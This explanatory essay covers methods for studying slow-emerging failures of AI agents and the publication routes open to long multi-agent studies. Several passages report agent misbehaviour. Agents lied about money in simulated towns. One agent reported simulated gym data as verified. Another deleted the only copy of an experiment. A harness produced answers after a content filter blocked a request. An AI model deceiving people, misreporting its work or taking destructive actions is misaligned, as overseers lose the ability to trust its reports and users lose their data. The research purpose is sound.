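Some failures of AI systems appear only after weeks, but researchers don't always have to wait that long to study them. They can replay recorded events at high speed, calculate long-run behaviour from short tests, or learn more from each existing run. Every shortcut relies on an assumption about how the failure arises, and gives misleading results when that assumption is wrong.

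### Replaying recorded events

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays weeks of real events to agents. It uses news, Reddit posts, company filings and market prices from March to June 2026, and a simulated clock controls what the agent can see. At noon on 10 April, for example, the agent can read only what was public by then. When the agent decides to wait, the clock jumps ahead, so a quiet night takes no real time.

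| Task | Simulated time | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Price check | 14 days | Report the prices of three assets every hour |
| Broker account | 14 days | Protect each trade within two hours and answer demands for funds within four |
| Breakout news | 28 days | Warn that a prediction market is about to move sharply |
| Popularity prediction | 30 days | Recommend new Reddit posts that will attract at least 50 comments in a day |
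| Daily digest | 30 days | Deliver ten popular posts from the previous day |
| Forecasting | 31 days | Keep probabilities up to date for 60 questions about world events |
| Resolution detection | 45 days | Recognise from the news when events have settled a question |
| Company filings | 61 days | Record new filings by 33 companies before the next market opening |

Jin and colleagues tested eight inexpensive models with three ways of deciding when the agent wakes up, and ran each combination three to six times. Each run cost from about a cent to the $20 limit.

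The replays revealed failures that a short test would miss. In one run of the daily digest task, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. Average accuracy was 42% in that version of the task, where the agent chose how long to sleep, and 96% when a fixed schedule woke it. Both versions used the same recorded month, so different events can't explain the gap.

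On each of the eight tasks, differences between repeated runs of the same combination were the largest source of variation among that task's five strongest models. Some runs differed because of a habit that affected everything the agent did, such as sleeping too long. Researchers need more runs to average out such habits, because adding events to each run won't do it. Replay makes extra runs easy to add, but they all use the same news. They show how much results depend on chance in the agent's own behaviour, but reveal little about how it would cope with a different month.

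Replay fails when the agent's actions should change what happens next. The recorded Reddit users can't answer the agent, and its warnings can't affect the recorded prices. An agent that negotiates or sells would soon need responses that nobody recorded. The method therefore suits monitoring and routine work, but it can't show a feedback loop between an agent and its surroundings. The recordings also go out of date, because a newer model may have learned during training what happened in April 2026. Jin and colleagues released their collection software so that others can record later months.

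### Calculating long tasks from short ones

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is

S = p^n

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so it fails almost two times in three. If this formula holds, researchers can measure per-step reliability on short tasks and calculate the success rate on long ones.

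*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested the formula on nine models and four kinds of synthetic task of up to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances. The formula fitted better than either a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations.

Even where the formula holds, small errors in p become large errors in the forecast. Suppose a team runs 200 ten-step trials and the agent succeeds in 90.4% of them, as it would on average if p were 0.99. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Raising each end to the tenth power gives a forecast success rate of 23% to 57% for 100 steps.

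In the other eight combinations, success followed a threshold or a cliff. Strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. Tests below that length would put p close to 1 and predict success on tasks of nearly any length. For example, on a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at two and four steps, and succeeded 87% of the time at eight. The formula then predicts 0.87² ≈ 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Researchers can guard against this error by testing several lengths, including some close to the one they care about, although the longer tests reduce the saving.

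Averages can mislead too. The paper reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps, although 0.61^8 is about 2%. The gap may arise because the projection averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, and a few nearly perfect combinations keep the average high. A developer needs the figure for a specific model and task.

The assumption that steps are independent is also wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. The formula can still hold if one mistake ruins the task, because then only the timing of the first mistake matters.

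The formula does break when agents recover. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages helped them to correct it. Agents operating a computer did so only 19% of the time. In the 100-step example, 63% of runs contain at least one mistake. Adding the runs that recover gives

software: 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.72 ≈ 82%

computer use: 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.19 ≈ 49%

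Two agents that make mistakes equally often can have very different success rates on long tasks if one recovers from its mistakes more often. A short test that stops at the first mistake measures how often an agent makes mistakes but not how often it recovers, and forecasting success on long tasks requires both.

### Tasks that take a person days

METR's figure of up to 27 hours for public models is a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on tasks with checkable answers double about every 3.6 months. If this trend continued, models would reach a horizon of about 160 hours, a month of full-time work, in a little over nine months.

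However, succeeding half the time is far from what a safety case needs. If a model's failure rate were constant over the length of a task, a 27-hour horizon would imply 95% success only on tasks of about two hours:

27 × ln(0.95) / ln(0.5) ≈ 2.0 hours

On a 160-hour task, the same model would succeed less than 2% of the time. METR's original method assumes a different curve, in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could flatten again, or rise steeply, beyond the longest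 tasks anyone has tested.

The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in these times barely affect the doubling rate but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

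Time horizons also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are for someone new to the project. An agent running a shop has no finished product to check, and it has to deal with the results of its own past decisions. Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Time horizons are good evidence that agents can now do work worth observing for weeks, but they show little about how the agents would behave in that time.

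### From one agent's choices to a group's

Researchers can sometimes calculate what a group will do from tests of a single agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied agents that decide whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. To estimate the probability of sharing, they asked one model, Mistral 7B, the same question 200 times for each combination of accounts followed and accounts sharing. They then used these probabilities in a standard theory of how behaviour spreads through networks.

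The calculation closely matched full simulations with 1,000 agents. It predicted how far each post spread and how many agents had to share it at the start for it to reach at least half the network. Once researchers have measured the probabilities, they can make predictions for other networks without querying the model again.

The approach worked only because Baumann and Starnini measured how sharing depended on the number of contacts who had shared a post, as well as the fraction. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A calculation that used only the fraction treated these two cases as the same and gave wrong predictions, especially for networks in which some agents have far more contacts than others.

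These agents had no memory, so each decision depended only on the post and two numbers. An agent with weeks of notes can respond to so many details of its past that nobody can measure its response to every possible history. Errors can also build up. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) points out that one wrong prediction can change later situations. The method could estimate how quickly a harmful message spreads through a known network of simple agents, but it can't yet replace a long simulation in which agents form grudges or alliances.

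### Predicting the outcome from the first days

If the first few days of a run reliably predicted the rest, researchers could stop most runs early. Jin and colleagues came close to testing this. They started three copies of an agent, accepted the work of whichever had done best so far, and shut down weaker copies on days 2 and 7. In the popularity task, this method raised the average score for both models and all three ways of waking the agent. It cost about 1.6 times as much as a single run.

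Early results were informative in this task because agents tended to keep their initial habits. Agents that chose their own sleeping times changed them by less than an hour from week to week. One Qwen agent that checked Reddit every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that checked every six hours scored 38. In the breakout news task, where agents didn't have this problem, choosing the early leader raised the average score in only three of six cases.

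A short run can miss problems that appear later. One agent worked for a week and then slept for three weeks, and in the Claude town in Emergence World, the classifier flagged no deception for the first nine days. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a rough idea of how common late faults are. In the failed runs it examined from its main dataset, the original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through. If the same proportion held in a 30-day run, watching only the first five days would miss about half of these faults, even with perfect detection.

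To confirm that early results predict later ones, a team would need many complete runs, including those that looked hopeless at first, because otherwise it couldn't tell how many would have recovered. It would have to set its rule for flagging likely failures in advance and compare first-week results with those from the remaining weeks. The final score includes the first week, so using it would exaggerate the connection. The team should then report how many later failures the rule caught and how many it missed.

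To show that a run with a clean first week has at most a 5% chance of failing later, the team would need 59 such runs without a later failure, by the calculation behind the rule of three. With replay, these would cost at most $1,180, at the limit of $20 each. With 15-day simulated towns, they would take 885 run-days. Early warning therefore saves time only after someone has completed the full runs, and a new model might need a new set.

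Jin and colleagues may already have enough data for a first test. They ran each combination of eight models, eight tasks and three ways of waking the agent three to six times, for a total of 576 to 1,152 runs. Comparing the first week of each run with the rest would show which tasks give an early warning.

### Reading the logs of failed runs

Researchers who read a failed run's log, and not just its score, may find out why it failed. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

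For their main analysis, the researchers had Claude read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on, such as one that noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the mistaken belief or plan behind it.

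This suggests having an independent checker look for evidence the working agents have ignored, which wouldn't require longer runs. But the study examined only failed runs. If 72% of successful runs also contained ignored evidence against some belief, finding such evidence wouldn't help the checker identify runs that were likely to fail. Reading an equal number of successful runs would settle this. The researchers also didn't have humans check how reliably Claude classified the faults, although the origin it chose was within one step of a human-labelled decisive mistake in 59% of the runs where they could compare the two. The tasks were questions and programming problems in isolated environments, and many of the runs were short.

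Reading individual logs can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to count. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a company's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attributed the failure to one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 cases. The researchers noticed the pattern while reading, then counted the cases with a simple text search.

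Successful runs deserve the same attention. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A month-long deployment could include many such actions and still get the same final score.

People can't read every step of thousands of runs, and models aren't yet reliable substitutes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that people had already labelled. The best result was 27% in software engineering and 32% in computer use. A much smaller model they trained for the task did better, but about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. These failures were gradual, so a reader has to compare the agent's behaviour across the whole run instead of looking for a first mistake.

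### Learning from a few richly recorded runs

An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, open-ended task in a realistic setting, and researchers study how the agent worked as well as what it produced. Such runs are expensive, so researchers may do only one or two. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs for examining these runs.

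In their example run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to investigate a machine learning problem and write a paper. People had already written an unpublished paper on the same problem, which provided a comparison. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and together they generated about 13 million tokens. The software shows the agent's activities, messages from a human operator and token use on one timeline, with links back to the original log.

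A model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of research activity, and labelled only two as forming a hypothesis. Writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. Pilditch and colleagues also checked the references against three databases and confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 and 60 of the human paper's 69.

The timeline suggests that the agent spent its effort polishing a paper instead of developing ideas. But each output received only one main label, so the timeline may miss brief moments when the agent formed hypotheses. The labelling model gave 82% of outputs the same label in all five attempts, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right. The instructions and tools may also have pushed the agent towards writing. Researchers could test this by running the task repeatedly with and without a requirement to compare several ideas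 before drafting.

A single detailed run is most useful for deciding what to test next. Pilditch and colleagues state that their software doesn't make a small number of runs statistically sufficient.

### Failures that need real elapsed time

The best method depends on what makes the failure slow to appear.

| Failure | Suitable method | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten duties and missed deadlines | Replay | People and markets that respond to the agent |
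| Mistakes that occur at a steady rate | Calculation from short tasks | Sudden drops beyond the tested length |
| Behaviour that spreads among agents without memory | Measuring one agent's responses | Agents whose choices depend on a long history |
| A bad strategy adopted at the start | Early warning | Faults that enter later |
| Errors that agents had the evidence to correct | Close reading of logs | How often they occur across all runs |

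None of these methods is enough for agents that remember one another and change their shared surroundings. Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World on the premise that such groups need long, continuous runs, though researchers can also use it to stage a shortage or add a rogue agent instead of waiting for one. If all the participants are AI agents and nothing depends on live events, researchers can still simulate the passage of time, as in Vending-Bench, so the limits are the number of steps and the cost of computing.

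A study has to run in real time when the outcome depends on how people change, as it did at the café in Stockholm. Users may come to depend on a chatbot, and staff who have seen an agent succeed for two months may stop checking its work. Competitors and attackers also need time to learn how a system behaves. Researchers can still shorten the preparation for these studies by using replay and short tests to find technical faults first.

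## Publication routes for long-running and multi-system studies

Replay and short tests can't replace every long study, and a team that has watched a group of agents for weeks still needs somewhere to publish. A publication route could help by having no deadline, not requiring comparisons with other methods or models, or accepting results from only a few runs. The table compares the main routes open in 2026 with registered reports, which machine learning conferences have tried only at workshops.

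| Route | Deadline | Comparisons | Results from few runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | Once a year | Not compulsory, but reviewers often want them | Acceptable only if they support the claims |
| NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track | Once a year | A benchmark paper need not beat a baseline | Acceptable only if the analysis is rigorous |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal | None | Authors can often narrow their claims instead | Acceptable if the claims are modest |
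| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Yearly cut-off for acceptance by TMLR | With the study being repeated | Same as TMLR |
| Registered report | For the proposal only | Agreed before the experiment | Can't affect acceptance |

### A 15-day study under the NeurIPS criteria

NeurIPS (2026) asks main-track authors to choose a contribution type: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. None is named for long-running or multi-system work. Reviewers fill in the same form for every type but interpret its criteria differently for each. Authors can't change the type after submission, and the organisers reject highly similar papers sent to two types or tracks, so a team that chooses the wrong type has to wait for another conference.

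Suppose a team runs four copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Each town has ten agents built on the same company's model, and in three of the towns the agents start lying about their money after the ninth day. The team proposes no new method and tests no other model. The table compares this study with the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the main-track types and with three types in the Evaluations & Datasets (E&D) track.

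| Type of paper | What reviewers should look for | The four-town study |
|---|---|---|
| General | Well-supported claims and new insight | Fits if the claims are modest |
| Use-inspired | A need that people outside the conference already have | Doesn't fit, because the town is invented |
| Concept and feasibility | A highly novel idea with strong support | Fits only if the paper also proposes such an idea |
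| Negative results | A surprising result backed by deeper analysis | Could fit after further experiments |
| Benchmark (E&D) | A test that another team could run again | Could fit if the team turns the town into a scored test |
| Stress test of an evaluation (E&D) | A rigorous analysis of where an existing evaluation fails | Could fit if the model had passed a short honesty test |
| Human-centred evaluation (E&D) | A sound study of people interacting with AI | Doesn't fit, because no people take part |

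The general type is the most natural choice because its guidelines don't require a new method and tell reviewers to value unique data and new insight into existing methods. Reviewers may not follow these guidelines, though, if they care as much about novelty as ICLR's reviewers do.

To submit the study as a negative result, the team would have to do more than report that the agents lied. NeurIPS doesn't require authors to offer a remedy, but it excludes submissions that only report that an experiment turned out badly. The team could start a new run with the economy as it was on the tenth day and see whether the agents lie immediately, which would be a short enough experiment to finish before a deadline.

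The result must also contradict a widely held belief. If all four towns had stayed honest for 15 days, the finding would be useful to a developer writing a safety case, but few reviewers would be surprised. The study would have to compete as a general paper, so these criteria could add to the bias towards studies in which behaviour changed.

Concept and feasibility papers can make claims too broad for one paper to test fully. NeurIPS gives the example of capsule networks, a neural network design that its inventors tried on a small range of image tasks, leaving many of its properties for later work. Long studies, by contrast, usually contain much evidence about one setting and no large new idea.

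The use-inspired type would suit a study of real work, such as the AI-run café in Stockholm. Reviewers should expect unusual data in these papers, and the organisers' examples include a climate model tested over long periods on a single well-chosen dataset. But the paper must also offer insights that help others develop methods, so a record of the café's sales would not be enough.

### Re-running the study and reading its logs

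The E&D track does not require a better score. NeurIPS states that for benchmark papers "beating a baseline is not required", and for papers on evaluation methods a new way of framing the problem is enough. Reviewers of a benchmark should instead ask whether another team could run it from the paper's description.

The four-town team could meet that standard by publishing its software, instructions and settings. Using a downloadable model would let others repeat the study years later, though such a model may be less capable than the ones companies sell.

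If the main contribution is the simulation software, the authors must release working code when they submit. If it is an analysis of what happened in the towns, they can instead explain why they haven't released the code, and reviewers decide whether they can judge the claims without it.

Reading the 70,489 actions logged in Emergence World would take one person about 196 hours at ten seconds each. E&D reviewers are not allowed to use language models or agents, whereas the main track is running an experiment with approved AI support. In practice, reviewers will rely on the paper's summary, so the team should include a small random sample of the log that a person can check by hand.

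The human-centred type covers user studies, tests in which people try to make a system misbehave, and other work on how people and AI interact. The eight-week persuasion experiment would qualify if submitted with proof of ethics approval and fair pay for participants. The track has no equivalent type for studies of how AI systems interact with one another.

### A journal that lets authors claim less

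TMLR has no submission deadlines and no quota for acceptances. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel or doesn't set a record. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims.

This option is valuable when each new experiment takes 15 days. A reviewer might object that four towns are too few to show how often agents lie. Three out of four is compatible with any true rate above about 25%, by the one-sided 95% bound used earlier. Without another run, the authors could remove the claim about frequency and keep the claim that agents on this model can start lying after more than a week of honest behaviour.

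Readers must still learn something from the paper. TMLR's example of work that could fail this requirement is a class report that repeats published experiments without yielding any general insight. A diary of one simulated town might fail for the same reason.

*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) examined 4,865 submissions and found a median wait of 45 days between the third review and the decision. TMLR tells authors to respond within two weeks, which is one day too short for a 15-day run. But reviewers have up to four weeks to make their recommendations, and about 96% of decisions came later than that. A team that started another town when the third review arrived could therefore usually report the result before the decision. An eight-week run would fit in only about the slowest quarter of cases.

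The journal isn't always open, however. TMLR stopped taking submissions for about five weeks over the 2025 holidays.

TMLR rejected about 28% of the papers in Robertson's audit, which leaves an acceptance rate of 72%, compared with 39% of the papers that ICLR decided on in 2026. The journal isn't necessarily that much easier, because authors may send it different papers, but the rate matters for the earlier choice between four short projects and one long one. At 72%, the short projects have

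(1 − 0.28^4) / 0.72 ≈ 1.4

times the long project's chance of producing at least one publication, instead of 2.8 times at a typical conference.

Authors who publish in a journal can sometimes also present their work at a conference. In October 2025, TMLR joined the scheme through which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR present journal papers. Of the 88 papers that NeurIPS selected for its 2026 journal track, 64 came from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. Those 88 papers amount to one for every 60 that the conference itself accepted in 2025, so authors can't count on an invitation.

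In November 2025, TMLR also introduced a web format with interactive figures and videos. Readers could use it to follow a town day by day, which is difficult in a nine-page PDF.

### Replications, arguments and refutations

Researchers who repeat another team's published study can submit their work to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as an experiment at ICLR in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, after eight editions. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026* (2026), explains that such studies are hard to reward by the usual standard of novelty because they introduce no new architecture, record score or dataset. Many long studies of existing agents are hard to reward for the same reason.

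The track's rules limit how much it can help them. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires that TMLR accept the paper first and that the original work have appeared at a leading machine learning conference or journal since 2025. A replication of a study from a company's website, such as Project Vend, would therefore be ineligible. The papers stay in TMLR's proceedings, and authors present them only at the Sydney site. The track welcomes both failed and successful replications, so a team that finds a different outcome in its towns has no reason to withhold it.

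Position papers need no experiment, so a team could use one to argue for a long study and publish its design, then look for partners or money. The study's results would still need another venue. Yang, Li and Liu found that 32 of the 191 papers in their sample centred on a proposed experiment, and that 62.5% of these were accepted, compared with 59% of the whole sample. They would like more papers to give others a measurement protocol or a programme of experiments to build on.

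In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a further track for papers that correct influential work, including work whose results can be reproduced but whose conclusions are wrong. They argue that a few weeks of peer review is too little time to uncover deep flaws, and that reviewers who don't care about the original paper are often indifferent to a correction.

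This would be a good place for a 15-day study that contradicts a well-known conclusion from one-hour tests. But the proposed standards give most credit to corrections of influential papers, so a study of something nobody had tested before would get less credit.

### Venues outside the main conferences

Conferences on human-computer interaction are one venue for studies of how people change as they use AI. Researchers in that field already run studies lasting weeks, but Long and colleagues believe they still run too few. They note that many papers at the User Interface Software and Technology symposium (UIST) rely on technical tests or single sessions with users.

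A one-day workshop at UIST in 2025 was planned for an expected 30 to 35 people. Participants were to design a long study, build a rough prototype of the system it would need, and plan what data to log. The organisers listed practical obstacles such as software faults, participant dropout, and deciding how often to check in with participants without burdening them. They also wanted authors to explain more clearly what a long study can show that a short one can't, which suggests that reviewers in this field need persuading too.

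The workshop offered training and did not publish finished studies. Its organisers planned to produce materials including protocol templates and an annotated collection of long studies, which would make it easier to start one. They also asked how to treat an AI system as a participant that changes over time, but they focused mainly on people, so a study of a town populated only by agents might seem out of place.

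The Alignment Journal, which started inviting papers in 2026, covers multi-agent systems, long-term behaviour and rigorous studies of misalignment in advanced AI. Its editors also want more negative results. But they decline benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance.

A paper's main claim must remain significant without the particular model, dataset or benchmark. The finding that one company's agents lied in three of four towns would fail this test. An explanation of why agents with long memories begin to deceive when money runs short might pass. A team can therefore satisfy TMLR by narrowing its claim, but the Alignment Journal would want a more general claim, which four towns may not be enough to support. The editors also consider how easily others can reproduce a result.

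### Accepting a study before its results are known

In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before they run the experiment. If reviewers approve the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the outcome whether it is positive or negative. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), the format has helped psychologists publish more null results, and early feedback from reviewers would be especially useful in machine learning because computing is expensive.

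For a long study, the main advantage of having the plan reviewed first is that reviewers have to request changes, such as six towns instead of four or a second model, before the run starts. The deadline applies to the plan, which takes no longer to write for a 15-day study than for a one-day study.

The format also avoids the exaggerated estimates that result when conferences accept only significant findings from small studies, because studies that found little difference are published too.

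Machine learning researchers have tried pre-registration. After a small trial in computer vision, *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) piloted it at a NeurIPS workshop, and *The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) repeated the pilot a year later. Reviewers assessed the arguments and experimental design in each submission instead of comparing scores.

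The 2021 schedule left plenty of time for long experiments. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the workshop's website, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September, received decisions on 22 October and had until 7 May 2022 to submit their results. The 197 days between the decision and the results deadline were enough for 13 consecutive 15-day runs.

*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, the proceedings edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, contains 23 papers with results. The second workshop, in 2021, accepted ten proposals, but the computer science bibliography dblp, in *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists only three papers with results. The other seven studies may have been published elsewhere, since the proposals didn't count as formal publications, or they may have been abandoned.

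Accepting a study's plan before the work begins moves the risk of rejection to the start, when a team has lost only the time it took to write the proposal, but it doesn't guarantee that the team will finish the study. Teams are more likely to abandon long studies, because a research fellow may leave or a company may withdraw the model. A good plan would include a substitute model and specify who will finish the analysis.

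Finding reviewers is another obstacle. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that registered reports need qualified people to judge each plan. A field with strong conferences can still adopt the format. In software engineering, one conference introduced registered reports in 2020, and other conferences and journals followed.

A simpler method is preregistration, in which researchers have a third party timestamp their plan and make it public later. It requires no reviewers or changes to conference rules. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for such plans and calls on conferences, journals and funders to make them standard. She argues that because experiments with agents are so cheap to repeat, researchers can easily change the model, instructions or design until they get an interesting result, without readers being able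 to tell.

Long runs cost more, but teams can still report them selectively. Suppose a town collapses 20% of the time. A team that runs five towns and reports only the most dramatic has a 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67% chance of having at least one collapse to report. A dated plan that gives the number of towns would let readers ask what happened in the others, though it wouldn't oblige a conference to accept the paper.

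Neither method suits a first study of an unfamiliar system. Nobody planned to study the false pleas for money in Emergence World's Claude town, and a plan written beforehand would probably have focused on crime. The methods work better for a second study, which tests whether a pattern that surprised the first team appears again.

### Money that doesn't depend on a paper

Guaranteed publication is little use to a team that can't afford to run the study. One possible source of funding is the Alignment Project, launched by the UK AI Security Institute. It offers grants of up to £1 million and computing worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). At the illustrative price of $25,000 for a town of constantly busy agents, £1 million would pay for at least 40 towns, about half the 78 needed for the earlier comparison of collapse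 rates.

The scheme supports alignment research in general, so long studies have to compete with short ones for funding. If the funder judges applicants by their past conference papers, they will still be under pressure to publish quickly. A funder could reduce that pressure by paying for a fixed number of runs and requiring the team to release the logs regardless of the outcome.

Shared platforms spread the cost of running agents across many studies. The AI Village has kept its agents running for more than a year without waiting for a conference, and Kozobarich could study their failures without operating any agents herself. Such a platform could also keep the same downloadable model in use for years as a fixed comparison while newer models are released and retired. However, a platform's peculiarities affect every study that relies on it.

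### Prestige and standards

Researchers may avoid a special publication route if employers value it less. *An alignment journal* raises this problem with workshops, which don't give researchers a formal publication that helps their careers. A TMLR paper might not meet the Technion's conference-paper requirement, even if it is presented as a poster at NeurIPS.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point to low visibility. A critique in *Distill*, a respected online journal, has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. This is weak evidence about the venue, because critiques of famous papers may attract fewer citations wherever they appear. Concern about visibility is why they want their track inside the main conferences. As a precedent, they cite the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the organisers created partly because they received too few such papers. A contribution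 type for long-running studies within the main track would avoid giving those studies a lesser label.

The opposite worry is that special treatment would let in weak work. A simulated town runs by itself once someone has built it, so a venue that rewarded duration could receive many long logs from studies with no clear research question. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with refutations, which can be petty or wrong. In one case, researchers who had disputed another team's claim later found errors in their own experiments and revised their conclusions.

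Reviewers can accept fewer runs and still require that claims match the evidence. For any long study, they could ask how many runs the team started, how each one ended, and whether the team set the length in advance. Authors can answer these questions within a rebuttal period because none requires another run.
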